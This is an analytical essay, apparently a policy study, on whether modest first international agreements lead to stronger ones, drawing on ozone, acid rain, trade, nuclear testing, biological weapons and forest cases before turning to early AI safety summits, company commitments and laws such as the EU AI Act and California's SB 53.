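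Countries complied almost perfectly with the 1985 protocol, but critics said its cuts were too small to reduce the damage much. It also required the same 30 percent cut from every member country, regardless of where the sulphur fell. Thin soils over granite can neutralise very little acid, so sulphur does more damage there than on soils rich in lime.

The next sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, was based on the "critical load", the most pollution that an ecosystem can absorb without long-term harm. If a forest can absorb 5 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year and receives 25, the excess is 20. Negotiators aimed to remove about 60 percent of such excess, which here means 12 kilograms, so the forest would still receive 13. A computer model estimated which countries the sulphur came from and where they could remove it most cheaply. Governments used the results as a starting point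 for bargaining, and each ended up with its own target. In 1999 they applied the same approach to four pollutants at once, and in 2012 they added fine particles.

This history fits what incrementalists expect well. Governments began by measuring pollution together, came to trust the same data, and used them to write a more demanding agreement. A country that denied responsibility for its neighbours' dying lakes had to dispute figures that its own scientists had helped to produce. The critical-load targets would have been very hard to negotiate without years of shared data. However, the European monitoring programme began in 1977, two years before governments signed the convention. The convention gave it a permanent home and, after 1984, a reliable budget, but governments might have paid for it another way.

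It is harder to tell whether the early duties reduced pollution. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tested the effect of the 1985 protocol, allowing for the fact that countries chose whether to ratify it. Countries that ratified it cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect, so they would probably have made the cuts anyway. *Do collective actions clear common air?*, which covers 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002, likewise found no significant effect from either the 1985 or the 1994 sulphur protocol.

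Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached a different answer with a newer method. Isaksen compared each country that ratified a protocol with a weighted average of countries that did not, choosing the weights so that the two had followed the same emissions path before the protocol. The difference between them afterwards is an estimate of the protocol's effect. Ten years after the 1985 protocol, sulphur emissions in the countries that ratified it were on average 22 percent lower than in their comparison groups. The equivalent figures were 18 percent for the nitrogen oxides protocol and 20 percent for the volatile organic compounds protocol.

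Part of the disagreement may come from how each method handles long-term trends. *Do collective actions clear common air?* allowed every country its own curved trend over four decades. This avoids crediting a protocol with a decline that had already begun, but it can hide a real effect, because a gradual fall after signing may look like part of the curve. Isaksen's method avoids that problem, but it can't easily separate a protocol's effect from that of a domestic change of position at about the same time. West Germany, for example, went from opposing strong action to demanding it in 1982, when its citizens became alarmed about dying forests. It set strict limits for its power stations in 1983, two years before it signed the sulphur protocol, so its emissions would have fallen steeply anyway.

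Britain is a better test of whether membership changes a reluctant government. It belonged to the convention from the start but refused to sign the 1985 protocol. In 1994 it agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 percent from 1980 levels by 2010. By then its scientists and officials had attended the convention's meetings for more than a decade, and some of them had changed their minds about the evidence. But Britain had also privatised its electricity industry, and the new companies were replacing coal with natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur. In 1988 the European Community had also adopted binding limits for large power stations. Cutting emissions had become cheaper and partly compulsory, so Britain's change of position can't show that the meetings persuaded it.

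Sulphur emissions in Europe have fallen by at least 80 percent from their peak. Domestic politics, cheap gas and European law probably account for much of this fall. The convention did more to shape the later protocols than to reduce emissions, because its shared data let governments concentrate their cuts where they would do the most good.

### Trade: stronger rules that one member could disable

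The first trade agreement had more substance than the first agreements on ozone or acid rain. When 23 governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, they also exchanged about 45,000 tariff concessions. They intended GATT to be temporary, until they could set up an International Trade Organization with wider powers. The US Congress never approved that organization, and GATT stayed in place for almost half a century.

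Governments deepened the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade through eight rounds of bargaining. Each offered to lower tariffs on goods that others wanted to sell, in return for lower tariffs on its own exports. This gave exporting firms a reason to lobby their own governments to admit more imports. Industrial countries' average tariff on manufactured goods fell from more than 20 percent in the late 1940s to below 4 percent by the end of the last round in 1994. By then, governments had also begun to regulate subsidies, services and patents.

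When governments created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they also strengthened enforcement. The losing side in a dispute could no longer veto a ruling, which took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. A new Appellate Body heard appeals. If the loser still refused to comply, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs in response.

But they left a weakness in the new system, because appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. About 130 members have repeatedly proposed filling the vacancies, and in 2026 the United States blocked the proposal for the hundredth time, according to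 Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

Panels can still hear cases, but a country that loses can appeal to a body that has no judges, and the ruling then never takes effect. In practice, this has restored the loser's veto that governments abolished in 1995. The European Union, China, Brazil and other members have agreed to use a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States had imposed them under Section 301 of its 1974 Trade Act. Other governments accepted binding dispute settlement in the 1990s partly to stop the United States from acting on its own under that law.

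The paralysis of the appeals body is a problem for any theory in which agreements only get stronger, because the United States undid in about three years a reform that had taken nearly fifty to achieve. It objected to strong enforcement, which had produced rulings it disliked. A treaty that required less might have provoked less resistance. Still, the trade rules have not returned to their 1947 state, since most tariffs remain far lower and most governments still want an appeals body.

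### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, governments adopted measurable duties early. The GATT contained them from the start. For ozone, they came two and a half years after a general convention, and for acid rain, six years after one. The large improvements came after governments had agreed on numbers, which they could then measure progress against and tighten. These cases are therefore not evidence that governments can spend decades discussing general aims and then move to strong rules.

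Some powerful governments also wanted stronger rules to benefit people already alive. Americans expected fewer skin cancers, Scandinavians and Germans wanted to save their own lakes and forests, and exporters wanted foreign customers. The cases therefore provide little evidence about the temptation that worries Gardiner.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, most sulphur came from large power stations, and importers notice when a country raises its tariffs. Each round tended to make the next one less costly or more popular, through substitutes for CFCs, cleaner fuel or a larger export industry, although the agreements did not always cause these changes.

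These shared conditions may not have made the agreements grow, since they might be just as common among agreements that stalled. The differences between the cases also show which features an agreement can grow without. Only the ozone treaty let a majority tighten the limits for everyone, and only the ozone treaty used a ban on trade with outsiders and a dedicated fund to bring in nearly every country. The acid rain agreements had none of these features, but their negotiators worked within one region, and many of the governments were also subject to European law, which had its own court.

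Trade is the only one of the three cases where an injured country can easily punish a violation in kind. If a country raises its tariffs unlawfully, its partners can raise theirs, and their firms that compete with imports may welcome the increase. A government that retaliated against a neighbour's sulphur emissions by burning dirtier coal would damage its own lakes before its neighbour's.

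## Cases where strong rules stalled: nuclear tests, biological weapons and forests

Critics of weak first agreements can point to cases where governments signed something modest and the stronger agreement came decades later or never. Three well-documented cases concern nuclear tests, biological weapons and forests. In each, some governments had asked for much more than they got, so historians know which governments objected to a strong agreement before the weak one existed, and why. If those governments kept making the same objections afterwards, the weak agreement probably didn't create the opposition, though it may still have weakened the supporters of a strong one.

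### Nuclear tests: out of the air and under the ground

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Fallout from open-air tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth. According to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, public concern led the Americans and the Soviets to stop testing that November. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

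The talks stalled over inspections. Governments could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but a small one underground looked much like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leaders suspected the Americans of wanting to spy. In December 1962, according to an account from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev indicated he might accept two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted seven, and early in 1963 the talks deadlocked again. At the end of May, 34 US senators proposed offering a partial ban instead.

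That summer Khrushchev stopped insisting that a treaty cover underground tests, and the three governments settled the text in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions if no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders, as NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* explains. In the preamble, the three governments said they would keep negotiating to end all tests "for all time". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy saw a test ban as a first step towards nuclear disarmament.

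Testing then sped up. The Arms Control Association counts about 590 tests by the three governments from 1945 through 1963, or 31 a year, and about 1,200 underground tests from 1964 through 1992, or 41 a year.

The treaty did far more to reduce fallout. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from tests peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about 5 percent of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. By then, open-air testing had become hard to defend even for governments that had not signed the treaty.

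The best argument that the treaty delayed a full ban starts from this success. Fallout was the part of the problem that affected voters at home, and much of the pressure for a full ban came from people who were afraid of it. Moving tests underground removed most of that fear and let the weapons laboratories continue their work. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64 percent of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. In the experiments on crowding out, people tended to overrate the weak measure. Americans in 1964 may not have made that mistake, because many of them had mainly wanted less fallout and the treaty gave them that.

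The polls can't show how much of this fall the treaty caused. The Cuban missile crisis had passed without a war, relations between Washington and Moscow had improved, and Boyer gives several other reasons, including the Vietnam War, which soon absorbed many peace campaigners. IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, maintains in *30 years later* (2026) that pressure for a full ban continued, though it evidently had less effect.

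Better evidence comes from the treaty's passage through the US Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, would support the treaty only with several safeguards, the first of which was an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests. To get the partial ban, Kennedy had to agree to continue the tests that a full ban would have ended. For the next three decades, thousands of people in the laboratories and at the Nevada test site had jobs that depended on those tests.

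However, nobody could have signed a full ban in 1963. The deadlock over inspections predated the partial treaty. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified American records, concludes that pressure for testing on both sides had ended the earlier pause and then shaped the treaty. Although public fear of fallout was high in 1961, the Soviet government resumed testing that autumn with some of the largest explosions in history. A full ban would also have been much less likely to win Senate approval than the partial one, which needed the safeguards to win over the military.

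Inspections explain less of the delay after that, because seismologists got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They and Britain resumed talks on a full ban in October 1977, but the talks lapsed in 1980. According to NTI, the United States announced in 1982 that it would not resume them and would pursue the 1974 limit and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. It openly preferred weaker agreements to a stronger one, but the Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons, so it would very likely have refused a full ban whatever treaties already existed.

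Other governments tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a full ban, a goal already stated in its preamble. Enough of them requested an amendment that a conference had to be held in 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could block it because the treaty requires all three original parties to approve any amendment.

Defenders of the partial ban see it as more than a health measure. It came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis and showed that the two superpowers could agree on limits to nuclear weapons. Five years later, both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised never to acquire such weapons. That treaty's preamble recalls the 1963 promise to end all tests. But China's first test in 1964 had also given the superpowers reason to worry about the bomb spreading, and they first had to settle a quarrel over whether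 West Germany would share control of NATO's nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty did little by itself to stop a determined newcomer. India had signed it and still carried out its first test in 1974, underground, as the treaty allowed.

The link from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to the full test ban is clearer. In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, and alongside that decision the nuclear powers agreed to finish a full test ban by 1996. The partial ban therefore led to the full one indirectly, through another treaty and over 33 years. The full ban also depended on the end of the Cold War, after which Moscow and Washington had both stopped testing anyway.

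Negotiators in Geneva needed unanimity for the new treaty and didn't get it, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. The CTBTO (2026), which is preparing for the treaty to take effect, reports that 179 countries have ratified it but nine of the 44 have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

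The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Republican senators argued that a full ban would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected, which were also the main objections in 1963. Cheating remains a concern. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect the kind of muffled nuclear tests that China allegedly conducts in secret.

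Even so, countries have tested on only ten occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has tested this century. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests because other countries were testing. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume them, and by late September 2026 the United States had not tested. Russia has also threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). For now the full ban works as soft law, backed by a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, over 90 percent of which are running.

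### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which his advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. Britain was already proposing a treaty to ban them. Its draft would have let the UN investigate reports of their use, but negotiators dropped that provision. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The convention required little change from the United States, which had already decided to destroy its stocks, but a great deal from the Soviet Union, which did not comply.

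Instead the Soviet government expanded its programme. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories with a civilian cover. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

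The convention failed at its central purpose, since one of its main sponsors secretly broke it on this scale. But that doesn't show that it delayed a better agreement. The Soviet Union had refused to allow more than a few inspections a year to check for nuclear tests, and was very unlikely to open its microbiology laboratories to inspectors in 1972. The convention also wasn't the reason the United States gave up its biological weapons, since Nixon had decided to do that more than two years earlier.

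The disclosures gave governments a reason to try again. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which members would declare relevant laboratories, receive visits and allow investigations. By early 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it. American officials said that inspectors would probably miss a hidden weapons laboratory, because the same equipment is used to make vaccines. They also said that visits could expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Several other governments had reservations about the draft, but because the United States had rejected it, they never had to defend them.

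The convention may have made this refusal easier. The United States could reject the protocol and still truthfully say that it supported the ban on biological weapons. Without a convention, it would have had to explain why it was rejecting the only proposed ban. But the American objections concerned what inspectors can find in a laboratory, and they would have applied equally to a first treaty.

The weak 1972 treaty on biological weapons didn't stop governments from reaching a strong one on chemical weapons, although they needed 21 years. During the talks before 1972, many governments had wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon, and some feared that a separate biological ban would reduce the pressure for a chemical one. They got an article in the 1972 treaty that commits members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, with compulsory declarations,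 routine inspections and an organisation to carry them out. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the article did, and chemical weapons are easier to police because an army needs them by the tonne.

Defenders of the biological convention mainly point to its norm against these weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, acknowledges in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call it weak. But biological weapons have not become widespread, though many commentators feared they would, and Guthrie gives the convention a major part of the credit. Hardly any government now claims a right to such weapons, which fits his view. However, a 1925 treaty had already banned their use in war, and armies had their own reasons to dislike weapons that act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. Public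 endorsement is also an unreliable measure of the norm's strength, because the Soviet government endorsed it for nearly twenty years while running its biological weapons programme.

In 2022 members finally put verification back on the agenda by making it one of seven topics for a new working group, as listed in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. That figure overstates their progress. The group works by consensus, so any delegation can withdraw its consent to the agreed parts if it dislikes the whole, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The chairman told delegates, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody", after they began refusing in public, on the first morning in August, to confirm paragraphs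 that they had accepted in private.

The draft wouldn't give the convention inspectors. It would create one body to review new science and another to organise assistance between countries, and leave verification to a further working group. Delegates were still arguing over what that group may discuss and whether anything it proposes could be legally binding. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum would be a better place to continue, and Guthrie thinks the 1925 treaty would be an obvious choice.

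The test-ban organisation has nearly 300 staff and about $130 million a year to prepare for a treaty that isn't in force. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but its support unit has only a few staff. Its negotiators in 1972 left monitoring for later and got the ratifications, whereas the test-ban negotiators in 1996 built the monitoring system before they had theirs.

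### Forests: a body that cannot make policy

In 1990 the leaders of the seven largest rich democracies called for a world forest convention. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They regarded forests as national property and objected that countries that had cleared their own forests long ago now wanted others to preserve theirs without payment. At the Rio summit in 1992, governments settled for a "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles for a global consensus" on forests (REDD-Monitor, *The Glasgow Declaration on forests is far from unprecedented*, 2021).

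The UN then set up a temporary panel on forests in 1995, a second temporary body in 1997, and the permanent UN Forum on Forests in 2000. The first two bodies took five years to agree on about 270 proposals for action. According to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*, the Forum's secretariat found that by 2004 most countries had not yet decided whether to carry them out.

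The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues in *Hostage to Norms* (2005) that governments deliberately made the Forum a hollow entity without decision-making powers, so he thinks it is a mistake to describe it as a failed attempt. His evidence is what governments did after repeatedly failing to agree on a policy against deforestation. They could have abandoned the talks, but they created a permanent body, open to every UN member, and limited it to discussion and coordination. Theories in which states build institutions to get the benefits of cooperation can't easily explain this, because the Forum could not deliver those benefits. Dimitrov's explanation is a norm of environmental multilateralism. Governments feel that they must be seen to deal with global environmental problems together, so even those that want no policy would rather keep talking than walk out.

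In 2020 Dimitrov extended the argument to "empty institutions", whose mandates leave them unable to make or carry out policy. His other examples are the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen climate accord. He argues that governments use such bodies to hide the failure of negotiations and to fend off demands for something that works. In the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he says states use them as an excuse to say "We don't need anything else". His concept resembles Gardiner's shadow solution but is easier to check, because anyone can read a mandate and see which powers are missing.

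The Forum's founding resolution supports part of the argument. It required the Forum to consider, within five years, the outline of a mandate for a legal framework on forests. Governments that wanted a treaty, such as Canada, could treat this as a promise, and opponents could answer earlier demands for one by pointing to the coming review. At the review in May 2005, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, delegates failed to agree on how to strengthen the arrangement or even on a ministerial statement. They did provisionally accept four global goals.

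In 2007 the Forum adopted another non-binding text. In its foreword to *International Forest Policy*, a survey by McDermott, O'Carroll and Wood (2007), the secretariat called the text a "historic milestone". Kunzmann asked in *The Non-legally Binding Instrument on Sustainable Management of All Types of Forests* whether it was a move towards a legal regime. Nineteen years later there is still no world forest treaty.

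The Forum's lack of powers is easy to document, but Dimitrov's claim that it acts as a decoy is not. Few people outside forest policy have heard of the UN Forum on Forests, so it can't distract many of them. IISD's *UN Forum Prepares for 2030 Review of International Arrangement on Forests* reports a steep drop in contributions and one participant's suggestion that donors may be withholding money because they see the Forum as "a talk shop". Summit pledges probably do more to reassure the public. When more than 100 leaders promised at Glasgow in 2021 to end forest loss by 2030, Colombia's president called it a "landmark commitment", and it took a critical blog to list the earlier declarations. IUFRO's *Policy Briefs* (2024), from a world network of forest scientists, describes the result as an "'Olympics' of pledges and targets".

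The Forum and its predecessors didn't end negotiators' demand for a treaty, either. IIED's *The Development of Global Forest Policy* finds an underlying preoccupation with a binding agreement in all three UN processes. Governments also changed sides for reasons that had little to do with the Forum. The United States wanted a treaty in 1990 but opposed one by the end of the decade. Malaysia went from opposing a treaty to supporting one once it saw that agreed international standards might protect its timber exports from boycotts. From 2011 to 2013, European governments negotiated their own binding forest agreement outside the Forum but failed to finish it.

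A different reply is that the Forum matters too little to obstruct anything. The book *Forest Governance* asks whether the many forest initiatives can change established practices or are doomed to fail, and concludes that both happen, depending on geography and local conditions. Brazil cut forest clearing in the Amazon by about 80 percent between 2004 and 2012, mainly with satellite monitoring, police raids and new protected areas. The UN's food and agriculture agency estimates that worldwide deforestation fell from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million a year between 2015 and 2025. The Forum's secretariat said at its May 2026 session that things were "moving in the right direction" but too slowly to meet the goals for 2030, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). Little of this progress seems to have started in the Forum,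 and an expert panel convened by IUFRO had judged in 2010 that the international forest regime achieved rather less than the sum of its parts.

### Did anyone stop trying?

None of the three cases offers a clear example of a government giving up an achievable stronger agreement because it already had a weak one. The governments that blocked a strong forest treaty did not want one at the time, and those that did want one kept asking for it. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 because it objected to the protocol itself. The Reagan administration chose weaker limits on nuclear tests over a full ban in 1982, but it would have wanted the weaker limits anyway.

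Kennedy and Khrushchev were the two people best placed to treat the partial test ban as a first step towards a full one, and Kennedy had said he wanted to. But he was dead within four months of signing, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following October. Their successors turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and left the full ban alone for more than a decade. No one knows whether Kennedy and Khrushchev would have gone back to it, given that there was less public pressure and the United States had promised to keep testing underground.

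The partial test ban also weakened public pressure for a stronger agreement, because it removed a harm that large numbers of voters felt in their own lives. The biological convention and the forest principles removed no such harm, so there was little public pressure for them to weaken. A first agreement may therefore be most likely to cause delay when it fixes the part of a danger that frightens people and leaves the rest. Public concern about ozone may have faded in a similar way in the United States after the 1978 ban on most CFC sprays, until the ozone hole gave people a new reason to worry. Underground testing never caused as much alarm, and the tests continued until the Cold War ended.

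## What early AI agreements have required and what followed

Governments made their first broad agreement on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023. Since then, governments and companies have signed several more, nearly all of which are not legally binding. Three years is a short record, but ozone negotiators needed less time to get from a convention that required no cuts to a protocol with binding ones.

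| Date | Agreement | Who joined | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study the risks together and meet again | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The companies themselves |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed, only the EU has ratified | Keep AI consistent with human rights and democracy | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force |
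| Feb 2025 | Paris summit declaration | 58 countries, without the US and UK | Pursue open, inclusive and ethical AI | Nobody |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Cooperate voluntarily to spread AI's benefits | Nobody |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | 9 countries and 9 companies | Disclose risks, support outside tests "where appropriate", be able to shut models down | National authorities, where they have set standards |

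### Bletchley: a promise to keep talking

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and agreed that each would make its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They set a date only for their next meeting. An agreement could hardly require less, so if this one led to stronger ones, that must be because of what people did with it afterwards.

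Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. The report is easier to trace to the summit than anything else that followed. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work and now co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading companies met without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and everyone present recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing.

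People soon described this as a promise by companies to let the institute test models before release, but the published statement does not go that far. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Later that year the British institute and its American counterpart tested new models from two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, before their public release. The companies therefore gave some access, but they gave it late and could withdraw it.

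Several other countries set up AI safety institutes in 2024, and ten members launched an international network that November. The summits probably contributed to these later institutes, but less to the first two, in Britain and the United States. Britain had created a frontier AI taskforce months before the Bletchley summit, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety two days before it began.

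The institutes have outlived the governments that founded them, but under new names. In 2025 Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Incrementalists would point out that a hostile administration kept the American institute open. Its staff still test models, although the tests now focus more on national security and industrial standards.

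### Seoul: sixteen companies and a deadline

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the framework would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. A company that couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The details were due before the following summit, in France in early 2025.

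Each company chose its own thresholds. A company would be keeping the commitment whether it decided to stop if a model gave an amateur real help in making a dangerous virus, or only if a model could make mass casualties likely without expert help.

Even so, the Seoul agreement required something new of most signatories. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit, but most of the others had nothing comparable. Then, in early February 2025, just before the French summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks. The EU was drafting rules that would require something similar, so some of these companies might have written one eventually. But without the Seoul deadline, it is hard to explain why so many frameworks appeared within about two weeks. That timing is the best evidence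 that an early AI agreement changed anyone's conduct.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. According to Longterm Wiki, there were twenty signatories, including those who joined after the summit, so at least eight had missed the deadline by many months. xAI's document was only a draft, which the company said it would finish within three months but took about six to complete.

In 2025 Lily Stelling and three colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the quality of all twelve frameworks. Their 65 criteria were based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it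 would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

SaferAI's standard is much higher than the one the companies signed in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. A company could meet all the Seoul terms and still fail by a nuclear regulator's standards. But the missing pause thresholds are a problem even by the Seoul standard, because a promise to stop at a threshold means little until the company specifies it.

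Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen companies on eight commitments those companies had made to the White House in 2023, which covered matters such as testing, security and research. They broke the commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would also score zero, so the zeros show that outsiders can't verify the promise, though the companies may have kept it.

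Companies have also changed what they promised. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Both companies gave competition as a reason. The Seoul text did not prevent such changes, since companies set their own thresholds and could change them.

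Campaigners have occasionally used the commitments as Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of norms would predict. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published the safety information only weeks later. Google denied it. The companies, unlike the governments at Bletchley, had promised something definite, so the parliamentarians had a case to make, but they had no court or inspector to take it to.

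### From company pledges to law

Two bodies of law now require much of what companies volunteered to do at Seoul. The European Union reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 independent experts working with the European Commission finished a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Signatories must write a safety framework, define levels of risk and state which they would accept. Most of the large American developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

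European legislators had been working on rules for such models since before the Bletchley summit, so the legal duty does not come from Seoul. The voluntary pledges probably had more influence on the format. Under the Act, officials must take account of "international approaches" when they arrange codes of practice, and the code's risk levels and planned responses closely resemble the thresholds and mitigations that companies had accepted in 2024. Without the Seoul summit, Europe would very likely have regulated the same risks in the same years, but the drafters would have had three or four company frameworks to learn from instead of twelve.

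California's law is easier to connect to voluntary practice, because the legislators cited that practice in their findings. In September 2025 the state adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The legislators wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said the law would formalise what it and other developers already did.

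About half of those frameworks had appeared just before the Seoul deadline, so the summit plausibly helped turn a habit of a few companies into an industry practice. The push for a law had begun earlier. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a previous bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would also have required developers to write safety protocols, and would have held them liable for some of the harm their models caused. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The voluntary frameworks probably weakened companies' resistance to a law, because companies found it much harder to object to a requirement to publish documents they had already published.

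The new law, SB 53, is binding but not especially deep. A developer still chooses its own thresholds and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days, but it can no longer lawfully ignore the framework in force. The law requires little beyond reporting from a company that already kept its promises, and considerably more from one that treated its framework as publicity.

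Critics of voluntary pledges can cite Britain, which hosted Bletchley and co-hosted Seoul, though there is little sign that the pledges delayed binding rules there. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This is close to what Gardiner would predict, that officials asked about a strong measure will point to a weak one. The Labour Party then won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Newspapers reported that ministers were holding back to stay in step with the Trump administration.

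### The summits move on to other subjects

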